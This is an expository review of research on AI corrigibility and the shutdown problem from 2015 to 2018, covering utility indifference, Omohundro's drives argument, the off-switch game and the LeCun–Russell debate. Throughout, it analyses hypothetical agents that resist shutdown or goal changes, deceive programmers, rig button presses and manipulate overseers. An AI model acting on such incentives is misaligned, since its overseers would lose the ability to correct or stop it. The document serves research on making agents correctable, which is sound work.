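# How DeepMind and Berkeley's CHAI took up the corrigibility and shutdown problem, 2015–2018

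## Background: why an agent that maximises might resist being stopped

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, alter it or turn it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea in *Corrigibility*, presented at a workshop in January 2015. They also posed a toy version, the shutdown problem, which is to find a utility function that makes an agent shut down when a button is pressed, without trying to prevent or cause the press. They did not find one. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, published a paper on safely interruptible agents with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. The same year, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot that can disable its own off switch would choose not to. All three papers concern a machine and a person who may want to stop it,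 but it is much less clear that they concern the same problem.

This work came from four institutions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the 2015 paper's other three authors worked, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Armstrong's employer, was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. DeepMind is a London AI company that Google bought in 2014. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is Stuart Russell's research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. It announced its launch on 29 August 2016 in *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years recommended by the funder Open Philanthropy (2016).

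### Maximising, planning and learning

An agent, in this literature, is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses: a function from what it has observed so far to an action, or to a probability for each action. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that rank higher. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. If p(o ; a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, the agent chooses the a that makes this sum largest:

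Σₒ p(o ; a) · U(a, o)

The function U can count games of chess or cups of coffee. The formula has no separate term for survival, and the argument below depends on the claim that an agent might resist being stopped even without such a term.

In reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training shifts its policy towards actions that bring more reward in total, usually counting later rewards for somewhat less than early ones. A reward is a signal that reaches the agent, whereas a utility function can rate the state of the world whether or not the agent ever observes it. In a March 2008 talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro illustrated the difference with a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make the register as large as possible, it can skip the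 chess and increase the number directly, but this gains it nothing if its goal is to win actual games.

The difference between planning and trial-and-error learning matters more for what follows. In an invented example that illustrates it, a robot crosses a kitchen to fetch coffee, with a reward of 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. On one crossing in ten, a person switches the robot off halfway. The robot could disable its switch before setting out.

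A planner has a model, a set of predictions about what follows from each action. If the model covers the person and the switch, the planner can work out that walking straight across is worth 0.9 and disabling the switch first is worth 1, even if nobody has ever switched it off.

A learner without a model keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and corrects the estimate after each attempt:

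new estimate = old estimate + α · (reward received − old estimate)

Here α is a small step size. Practical algorithms also add an estimate of the rewards still to come. After many crossings, the estimate for walking straight across settles near 0.9, while the estimate for disabling the switch stays at its initial value until the robot happens to try it. Unlike a planner, such a learner cannot foresee a shutdown and prevent it, but being stopped can change its habits. If the person stops it only on the short route past the sink, the estimate for that route falls and the robot comes to prefer the longer route, even though it has no representation of a switch.

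### The case that most goals favour staying on

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gave the argument for resistance its standard form. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. The claim is therefore about defaults, and it leaves open that a designer might find a way to counteract the drive.

Omohundro first argues that capable systems will come to look like expected-utility maximisers, whatever they are built from. In the talk he gave the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and fuel, and end up no better off by its own standards. Competitors have a reason to exploit such inconsistencies, and a system able to rewrite itself has a reason to remove them, including those that no competitor has found yet. The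 end point of this process is the rational agent of economics textbooks. This is the least rigorous part of the argument. The expected utility theorem, on which Omohundro relies, shows that an agent with inconsistent preferences is open to loss. His claim that real systems will notice and repair all their inconsistencies is an unproven forecast about engineering. Soares and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming agents that already maximise expected utility.

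Roboticists often respond to safety worries by saying they can always unplug the machine. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, considers that reply from the standpoint of a robot whose utility function counts games of chess won against good players. Futures in which someone unplugs the robot score very low because it wins no games while unplugged, so a robot that maximises this utility favours actions that prevent them. If it predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist scores higher still, since the utility function has no term that counts against murder.

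Russell's version has become the better-known one. In his June 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he described a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee and which has a strong incentive to disable its off switch so that nothing interferes. He wrote that such a machine would protect itself because it cannot do its job if it is dead, not because self-preservation is innate or put there by people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, sum this up by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

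The kitchen example shows exactly when the argument holds. Let p be the probability that the person switches the robot off, and c the value the robot loses by disabling the switch, in the same units as the coffee. Walking straight across is worth 1 − p, and disabling the switch first is worth 1 − c, so the robot disables the switch whenever c is smaller than p. In a public exchange of 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a similar toy problem in which the agent can press a button that switches off the human. He held that it will press the button however small the human's chance of interfering. That is correct if the agent loses nothing by pressing, as in his toy problem. If resistance is risky or uses up resources, the agent will resist only when c is smaller than p. A more capable agent will usually have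 a smaller c, which counts against the hope that greater ability will bring greater docility.

The argument applies to changes of goal as well as shutdown. Suppose a chess robot expects to play a hundred games next year, and its owner wants to alter its utility function so that it divides its time between chess and checkers. The robot evaluates the change with its current utility function, under which checkers is worthless. It would therefore count only fifty games of value instead of a hundred, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Soares and colleagues stress that an agent that maximises U may learn that its programmers intended a different function, U*, and still rate the switch to U* as a loss, because it uses U to rate the switch. They conclude that the agent has an incentive to deceive as well as to resist, since the programmers will leave it alone if they believe that U and U*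 are the same.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions. A system whose utility function refers to its own stored utility function might do best by rewriting it. If the function takes up a lot of storage, deleting parts that will never be used could be worthwhile. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for retaliation to its goals and reveal it as a deterrent. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, adds the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off, which gives no reason to stay on, and dismisses all such goals as irrelevant to most real systems. The 2013 essay describes an exception more relevant to shutdown, in which a system may accept a modification that preserves some of its original goals because it expects to be destroyed otherwise. A threat of shutdown can therefore make a system cooperate somewhat with correction, but only while the threat is credible.

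### The view that resistance has to be built in

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report an opposing view, that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. They cite a September 2015 interview with Yann LeCun, then director of Facebook's AI research, also available as Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. While listing misconceptions about machines and emotions, LeCun said there is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy, and that they will have destructive emotions only if people build them in.

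Omohundro and Russell could agree with this as a remark about instincts, since neither thinks the chess robot is afraid of death. But they claim that the robot would resist being stopped even without such an instinct, and the interview does not address that claim.

LeCun did address it in the 2019 debate, and his replies there are much stronger. He pointed out that the coffee robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a goal that can be finished, but not of a goal like winning as many games as possible. He also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, citing orangutans, which are intelligent but do not live in groups or try to dominate. This argument fails for an exact maximiser, because a gain of 0.1 counts the same wherever it comes from, but it may have some force for real trained systems, which are not exact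 maximisers. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, arguing on LeCun's side, objected that a robot which attacks people invites retaliation, which means that c is large in the kitchen example. Russell answered that he had only claimed what is optimal in the problem as he defined it, and that Zador's milder alternative, an impenetrable forcefield around the switch, was also something he was trying to avoid.

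LeCun's main reply was that nobody would be foolish enough to build a very powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective, or without some mechanism for adding terms when unforeseen bad behaviour came up. The first half of this reply shifts the dispute from whether the incentive exists to how hard it is to cancel. The second half assumes that the machine would accept new terms, which is the point in dispute. Adding a term changes a maximiser's goal, and according to the goal-preservation argument, it will resist such a change. The mechanism therefore works only on a corrigible agent, one that lets people use it. LeCun and Russell then argued over Facebook. LeCun noted that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier; Russell took this as proof that capable people do install the wrong objective. Both were right, and the episode broadly fits the 2015 paper. The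 objective was wrong, and the company could replace it because a recommendation system cannot resist the change.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the Responsible Intelligent Systems blog at Utrecht University, makes a different criticism. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the program's own search space, so it can never lead the program to resist being switched off. This is correct for existing chess programs. MuZero, DeepMind's later game-playing system, plans ahead with a model it has learned, but the model covers only the game, and no move in the game affects a power supply. Soares and colleagues say much the same of simple agents, which are easy to program to shut down at the press of a button. They say the problem starts when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the people near it or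 building other agents that have no button. The Utrecht objection therefore limits the argument to planners whose models include themselves and their operators, but does not refute it for those planners.

### Continuation, narrowing and replacement

A later paper on switching machines off can relate to the 2015 problem in one of three ways. It can continue the work, pursuing the same goal under the same assumptions. It can narrow the problem, making stronger assumptions to get further with one part. Or it can replace the goal with a different one that, if achieved, would make the original unnecessary.

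The 2015 paper states its aim and assumptions clearly enough that later work can be compared with it. It aims for a powerful system that has no incentive to resist the correction of errors in its goals and, ideally, has an incentive to help. It assumes that the system is a maximiser able to interfere with its own shutdown button, and that the programmers do not trust their first attempt at specifying its goals. It also assumes a ready-made utility function that rewards shutting down, which the paper calls unrealistic. It then sets out five requirements, including that the system obey the button and that any agents it builds do the same.

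| Evidence | Continuation | Narrowing | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | No incentive to resist correction | One part of that aim | Another aim, from which acceptance of correction should follow |
| What the authors assume | No more than in 2015 | Extra help, such as an agent that cannot reach its switch | A different starting point, such as an agent that does not take its own goal as settled |
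| Requirements met | More of the five than before | Some of the five, with the rest out of scope | Any of the five only as by-products, and only while the new assumptions hold |
| Method | Any that serves the old aim | One that depends on the extra help | One that works through the new aim |

Assumptions and requirements are the strongest of these kinds of evidence, because readers can check them against the mathematics. A paper's description of itself is weaker evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their model "an alternative formulation of this problem", which could describe a continuation about as well as a replacement. Method is the weakest evidence, since Soares and colleagues thought it quite likely that the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning would look nothing like theirs. A later author could give up on combining utility functions and still be continuing their work,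 provided the resulting agent had no reason to stop people from switching it off, even when its goal was wrong.

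## The 2015 problem: corrigibility, the shutdown button and utility indifference

In October 2014, three months before the workshop, MIRI's *New paper* announced corrigibility as a new problem area. Soares and colleagues define the property informally by four kinds of behaviour, which they offer as a minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
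2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. It therefore creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

They consider this so important that failing to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to give up on a project.

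The second condition forbids attempts, so it concerns the agent's intent as well as its actions. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that formalizing it directly would probably require a formal account of intent. Soares and colleagues work with incentives instead, looking for a utility function under which resisting or manipulating people never scores higher than leaving them alone.

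### Why not add penalties, or make the agent unsure of its goal?

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious proposal of subtracting utility for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button or building agents without shutdown buttons. Even with these penalties, an agent gains if its programmers wrongly believe it has the goal they intended, so a penalty for deception gives it a reason to search for unusual ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues consider any code that runs such a search dangerous, even if the search will probably find nothing. They compare the penalties to a poor repair for a toaster that burns bread, in which someone installs a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil.

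This argument assumes that the definition of deception has gaps, because the search would find nothing if the definition were perfect. But the problem already assumes that programmers can't specify complicated goals perfectly on the first try, and there is little reason to think that deception is easier to specify than other parts of those goals.

The other proposal is an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function and learns it from people. Soares and colleagues accept that such an agent may change its apparent preferences as it learns. They object that the programmers must also write the rule by which it learns, and the agent will resist correction of that rule. In an example that they call overly simplistic, the rule directs the agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. The programmers expect that if anything goes wrong, they can tell the agent they are dissatisfied.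 The agent sets out to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. Because it has no doubt about the rule itself, it resists anyone who tries to switch it off and stop the drugging.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong 2015), a companion paper at the same workshop, described another way for uncertainty to go wrong. It imagines an agent that gives equal weight to two views of what is right, baking cakes and killing people. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmer which view is correct. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and will bake one, which scores 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and causing three deaths scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

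Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action can shift the agent's expectation of which utility function is correct, whatever fact it takes as given. An agent that can predict the answer "cake" must then value cake already. He adds that it isn't clear how to design such an agent. Even if someone did, the agent would only lose its reason to avoid or rig the answers. The drugging agent's fault lies in the rule that turns evidence into goals, which Armstrong's condition doesn't change. A year later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless based the off-switch game on uncertainty about utility.

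### The three-step model and its five requirements

In the formal model, the agent first takes an action a₁. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent makes a single observation o, which includes whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action a₂. The agent knows the probability p(o ; a₁) of each observation given each first action, so it can predict how a₁ affects the chance that the button is pressed.

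The agent makes both choices using a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂). At the last step it picks the a₂ that maximises U, given what it has done and seen. At the first step it picks the a₁ with the highest expected utility, assuming it will choose a₂ this way.

The programmers supply two functions. U_N, the normal utility function, is their first attempt at writing down their own goals, and Soares and colleagues call it "potentially flawed, and therefore untrusted". U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single U that meets five requirements:

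1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Because U_N is "untrusted", a solution has to hold even if U_N is badly wrong. The second and third requirements would be easy to meet if the programmers could rely on U_N to rate interference with the button as low as they do.

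The five requirements also cover less than the informal definition. They cover deception only where it affects the button, and they don't require the agent to repair or report a broken button. Some later criticism concerns this gap. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for instance, faults indifference methods for failing to ensure honesty, which is part of the informal definition.

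Soares and colleagues state twice that they do not expect to use these techniques to install literal shutdown buttons. The button is a toy model for studying how to remove unwanted incentives, so a better-guarded physical switch would not solve the problem they are studying. For the same reason, a counterexample involving a coin and a tiny mechanical arm is a valid objection, even though it would hardly worry an engineer.

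### Why a fixed reward for shutting down fails

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. U_S assigns utility k to shutting down after a press, and less to anything else. On its own, U_S represents the same preferences for every such k. The size of k matters once U_S is combined with U_N, because the agent can then compare a future in which it shuts down with one in which it carries on.

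In a hypothetical example, the agent has a normal action and two manipulative ones, each of which lowers its U_N by 1 unit.

| First action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act normally | 10 | 50% | 5 + 0.5k |
| Discourage a press | 9 | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1k |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9k |

Discouraging a press beats acting normally if 8.1 + 0.1k is more than 5 + 0.5k, which holds when k is below 7.75. Provoking a press beats acting normally when k is above 10.25. Theorems 1 and 2 of the 2015 paper prove that such thresholds exist for any costly action that lowers or raises the chance of a press. For the first kind the threshold is

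v − (q · χ) / δ

where v is the manipulative action's value if nobody presses, q the chance of no press after the normal action, χ the cost of manipulating, and δ the amount by which manipulation raises the chance of no press. The figures above give 9 − (0.5 · 1) / 0.4 = 7.75.

Between the two thresholds, the agent neither discourages nor provokes a press, and k = 10 looks like a safe choice because it equals the best the agent can get if nobody presses. The width of the safe range depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating the press. If that loss is 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks from 7.75–10.25 to 9.775–10.025.

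The programmers would also have to know in advance how much utility the agent can obtain, and that amount changes while the agent runs. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. Continuing to run is then worth far more than k, so the agent has a reason to keep the button from being pressed. After a heavy loss, it would have a reason to get someone to press it.

If an agent wants to be shut down but can't reach the button itself, its best plan may be to do something so alarming that the programmers press it. This is the reason for the third requirement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement, on the grounds that an agent might rightly encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The objection has some force against the requirement's wording, which rules out incentives both to warn people honestly and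 to frighten them into pressing the button. But it doesn't justify giving the agent a fixed payoff k for shutdown, because an agent that wants only k has no reason to prefer the honest warning.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010) had already suggested, in *Utility indifference*, how to keep the two sides in balance without knowing the numbers beforehand. He imagined someone in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the detonator, the explosives or the person first, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent to the explosion. He took a random event, preferably a quantum measurement, that would set off the explosives with very high probability. Then he grouped all possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. Within each group, he adjusted the utility of the worlds where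 the event happens so that their average equals the average where it doesn't. He proved that the AI's decisions before the event are then the same whatever the event's probability. Much of the method's appeal was that nobody has to understand the original utility function to make the adjustment. He also warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might undermine the arrangement.

Soares and colleagues adapt this to their model by balancing the button press itself. They leave U_N alone if nobody presses, and after a press they add a correction f(a₁) to U_S:

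U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂), if nobody presses
U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁), if somebody presses

The correction has to make the two cases equally good in expectation after every first action:

E[U_N | no press ; a₁] = E[U_S | press ; a₁] + f(a₁)

Here E[U_N | no press ; a₁] is the average of U_N over the observations in which nobody presses, given that the agent took action a₁. Rearranging gives

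f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press ; a₁] − E[U_S | press ; a₁]

The first part is a bonus that compensates the agent for everything it would have achieved without a press. The second is a penalty that takes away whatever it expects to gain from U_S. Because f depends only on the first action, it is a constant once the agent has taken that action, and can't affect which a₂ is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though the agent's later choice depends on U, and U contains f.

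In the invented case, if the shutdown payoff k is 3, the normal action gets a correction of 10 − 3 = 7, so it is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Each manipulative action gets a correction of 6 and is worth 9 either way. Any other k gives the same totals. The chance of a press therefore no longer affects the agent's choice, and it acts normally.

By Theorem 3, the agent obeys a press by choosing its second action exactly as a U_S-maximiser would, which meets the first requirement. By Theorem 4, it ranks first actions purely by E[U_N | no press ; a₁], so it will not give up any U_N to change the chance of a press. Theorem 5 follows: before the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts just like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will, and if nobody does, it goes on maximising U_N. On one reading, this meets the fifth requirement.

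Armstrong's workshop paper considers making an AI believe that nobody will ever push its off button, but rejects the idea partly because false beliefs in a potential superintelligence could have dangerous and unpredictable effects. Indifference instead changes the agent's values and leaves its beliefs accurate. But by Theorem 5, the agent still acts as if the button will never be pushed, and this behavior causes both of the method's main failures.

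### No reason to keep successors obedient

Soares and colleagues ask what happens when the agent writes control software for the heavy machinery on a construction project. It can make the machines halt safely after a press, or it can skip that feature and save a little effort. Suppose the saving is worth 0.01 units of U_N, and U_S rates machinery that keeps running after a press as a disaster:

| Software | U_N if nobody presses | U_S after a press | Correction f(a₁) | Total after a press |
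|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines halt | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines keep running | 10 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves the feature out. The worse the disaster, the larger the correction that compensates for it, so the agent counts even the case where the button is pressed as a small gain. Theorem 6 generalises this: the agent prefers an action that is better under U_N by any amount, however badly U_S rates its consequences after a press. It will obey the button itself but will accept no loss under U_N to make sure that its successors do. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work, concludes that a designer should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function, which is what the penalty term does to U_S.

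The failure is hard to avoid because it follows from a strict reading of the fifth requirement. A real U_N-maximiser that expected no one to press the button would also skip the feature, so any agent that imitates it exactly must do the same and break the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues conclude that the two requirements are in tension, and ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. They note that "at all costs" is not a good answer, since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

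The two workshop papers disagree about whether Armstrong's own version does any better. His agent receives its shutdown signal along a wire, and a random event lets the signal through almost every time. The agent is indifferent to that event. The paper extends the method from shutdown to any change of goal from u to v, which brings it closer to corrigibility in general. When the change comes, the agent's utility becomes

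v − E(v | the change goes through) + E(u | the signal is blocked) + a constant

and Armstrong proves that it maximises u alone before the change and v alone afterwards. Soares and colleagues write that his version avoids the problem with successors, at the price of making the agent act as if it had incorrect beliefs and accept bad gambles. Armstrong himself is less optimistic. He concedes in a footnote that his agent may not be motivated to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and that it could create subagents without that machinery. One of his own lemmas supports the concession. It shows that an agent which knows it will soon maximise v is indifferent between present actions that affect only v. Keeping its successors obedient is such an action if it matters only after the switch.

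Indifference also leaves the button unprotected. Armstrong remarks that the AI may dismantle the setup if it needs raw materials, and he recommends adding more active measures. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a critique of the cooperative model behind the off-switch game, examines a cruder version in which the compensation for shutting down equals what the agent would expect to get once it had reached a state with a working button. Such an agent always uses the button's parts for something else if it gains even slightly by doing so. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would get by avoiding shutdown. The agent would then gain nothing by bypassing the button, but it would still have no reason to keep the button working.

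### The coin and the mechanical arm

Soares and colleagues show that Theorem 4 doesn't settle the second and third requirements, even though the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a button press. In their counterexample, changing that chance looks beneficial under U_N.

Suppose U_N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it just watches, whether anyone presses the button has nothing to do with the coin:

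E[U_N | no press ; watch] = 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5

If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads:

E[U_N | no press ; build arm] = 1 · 10 + 0 · 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm. The coin is still fair, so half the time the agent will shut itself down. But the correction compensates it for a shutdown with what it expects to get if the button isn't pressed, and the arm has raised that from 5 to 10. The agent treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as though it prevented the bad luck. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in criticising evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of performing them would be.

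The same reasoning works for outcomes of any probability. If the agent has a lottery ticket and an arm that presses the button unless the ticket wins, it values its prospects as if it had already won. It could take wild gambles and shut itself down in all but the best outcomes. If it couldn't reach its own button, it might commit itself to destructive acts after any poor outcome, so that the programmers would press the button. Causing the button to be pressed in either way violates the third requirement.

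Good news creates the opposite incentive. If an arm already existed that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it. Soares and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people. Suppose the programmers tend to shut the agent down just when it has received very good news as measured by the untrusted U_N, perhaps because U_N is wrong and the outcomes it ranks highly alarm them. The agent then has an incentive to change that tendency, which violates the second requirement in the situation the button was meant for.

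### A repair by causal intervention

Soares and colleagues suspected that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but left it for later work. Their formula conditions on the button not being pressed, which means working out what the world is probably like given that nobody pressed it. The alternative is to work out what would happen if an intervention from outside the normal course of events kept the button from being pressed. The two can give different results, just as a wet street is evidence of rain but hosing down the street doesn't make rain any more likely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this kind of intervention as do( · ).

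Arbital credits Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor with a version of the repair, and the forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* works out its consequences. In this report's notation for the two functions, the agent chooses its first action to maximise

q · E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(press)]

where q is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Olah and Taylor wanted the weights to match the actual chance of a press given the action chosen. The post mostly sets q to 1/2.

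The formula handles both earlier examples. Holding the button up has no effect on a coin, so the U_N term is worth 5 with or without the arm, and the agent gains nothing by building it. Since U_S now counts in the first decision, with no correction to cancel it, the agent also has a reason to prefer software that halts the machines. With equal weights, that software scores (9.99 + 0) / 2, about 5, while software that doesn't halt them scores about −500,000. Carey and Everitt agree that causal indifference improves on the original in this respect, because it gives the agent an incentive to be ready for shutdown instructions and to avoid building subagents that ignore them.

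The post nevertheless concludes that the repair fails. It describes the intervention as the roll of a hidden die. With a very small probability ε, an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down, and with the same probability, another mechanism pushes it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts only the two rare cases, in which nobody's actions affect the button, so the agent has no reason to push or guard it.

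For the same reason, the agent wrongly acts as if the state of the button were unrelated to whether a person wants to press it. Another party with more accurate beliefs can offer it bets that make sense only on that assumption, and the agent will accept them.

The other, worse problem is that the agent has a clear incentive to interfere with the people who would use the button, though it has none to interfere with the button itself. The rare cases that the agent cares about include some where people try to press the button, the mechanism blocks it, and they resort to bombs. Bombs would reduce the agent's U_N, so it prefers a policy that stops people from taking further measures after the button fails, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. The programmers could promise not to use bombs, but the post dismisses that as brittle and unrealistic.

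The post leaves open whether a cleverer formula would avoid this problem. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, also a forum post, claims to prove that an agent cannot robustly and coherently combine a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown with sane betting between actions that leave the event's probability unchanged. If the proof is right, indifference itself leads to bad bets, and changing the formula will only change where they occur.

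### What shutting down means, and other gaps

All of these constructions take U_S as given, but Soares and colleagues doubt that anyone could write it. An agent confined to a single computer could save its state to disk and switch off the power. A safe shutdown is harder to define for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. Dropping control of its machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it must first take down what it has built, parts of the agent have to keep running for hours or days. Requiring it to dispose of dangerous materials first could have unintended consequences.

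Carey and Everitt point out that a shutdown button is useful only if the person in charge knows when to press it, and that neither form of indifference gives the agent a reason to inform that person. Their definition for the shutdown setting therefore requires two things besides obedience. The agent must ensure that the human asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. Shutting the agent down must also never leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline, which rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable to avoid shutdown. They reported in 2023 that no algorithm yet met all the criteria in the 2015 definition.

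Several later papers claim more than the original did. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, offers a proof that a safety layer can make a utility maximiser corrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to meet the first, second, third and fifth requirements for any goal, with an extension for the fourth. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces the single combined function with a ranking of separate goals, with deference to people and access to the off switch at the top and the task at the bottom. This resolves the conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements by putting obedience ahead of any amount of task performance, which comes close to the "at all costs" answer that Soares and colleagues warned about. The ranking also includes a term for low impact, which might discourage endless checking, but only if it captures that kind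 of waste.

In a comment beneath Arbital's article, a reader raised a more basic objection. The reader had understood the point of corrigibility to be a kind of intellectual humility, and complained that indifference treats only some symptoms of its absence. This is a fair description of the method. An indifferent agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a button press, but it never considers that U_N might be wrong. Soares and colleagues would probably have accepted much of this, since they wrote that ideally a system would somehow understand that it may be flawed, and that nobody was close to formalising such an agent. The reader thought that a principled treatment of uncertainty about values would probably solve the switch problem, provided that the rest of AI control were solved too. Berkeley's researchers later tried a version of that approach in the off-switch game.

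## How the problem reached DeepMind and Berkeley

In 2016, DeepMind and Berkeley both took up the problem of stopping an agent. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", brought the problem to DeepMind himself. None of that paper's four authors worked on the Berkeley paper, so the evidence for how the problem reached Berkeley consists of citations, talks and funding.

### Armstrong's route to DeepMind

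*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, lists Armstrong at both FHI and MIRI. The two thank people at FHI, MIRI and DeepMind, and they trace their approach to Armstrong's 2015 workshop paper, which made "a first stab" at the problem with compensatory rewards. They say Soares and colleagues then used the same idea for utility indifference.

On this account, Armstrong contributed the central method of *Corrigibility*. His first version of it, from 2010, predates MIRI's work on corrigibility. DeepMind therefore owes more to Armstrong than to MIRI as an institution.

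Orseau already had some connection with MIRI's researchers. Two of the 2015 authors, Soares and Fallenstein, had worked on a model that Orseau helped to develop. When MIRI announced the paper, it listed as further reading an article by Orseau and Ring on "space-time embedded intelligence" and one by Soares and Fallenstein on problems of self-reference in the same kind of agent.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, researchers from FHI and DeepMind met every week and held monthly seminars on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. It isn't clear whether the paper grew out of these meetings or helped to start them. In Oxford University's announcement, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, Pickles quotes Orseau calling the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research", which suggests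 that it was fairly new. Ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford in May 2016 for a week-long workshop on "The Control Problem in AI", but this was too late to have prompted the paper, which the conference accepted on 6 May.

Armstrong co-wrote both papers, which is strong evidence that he brought the problem to DeepMind, but weaker evidence that DeepMind adopted the 2015 paper's aims. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function, whereas Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers don't trust theirs. The DeepMind paper's introduction doesn't use the word "corrigibility".

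DeepMind's interest continued without Armstrong. Jan Leike, whom FHI had hired in 2016, moved to DeepMind. In 2017 he and seven co-authors published a set of small test environments, including one for interruptibility.

### Russell's interest before 2016

Russell was already concerned about advanced AI when *Corrigibility* appeared. In *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), the charity evaluator GiveWell's notes from an interview with him, he refers to the "paperclip argument" of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI. In this argument, a machine pursues a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, at the expense of everything else. Russell thought the argument applied whether people wrote the machine's utility function themselves or taught it through rewards.

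Russell considered the lack of a technical framework the key obstacle to research on AI risk, and suggested that about a dozen researchers meet for a one- or two-week retreat to create one. He also named four people for GiveWell to consult. Bostrom was one of them, and none worked at MIRI, though such a short list is weak evidence of what Russell had read.

Russell was by then an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). That December, CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reported his view that critics had refuted many unconvincing arguments about AI risk, but that Omohundro and others had offered more substantial ones. The following April, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he defended the goal of AI that is "provably aligned" with human values. He hoped researchers could prove that a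 machine would learn most of those values, to the extent that people's behaviour reveals them. His group later took a similar approach to the off switch.

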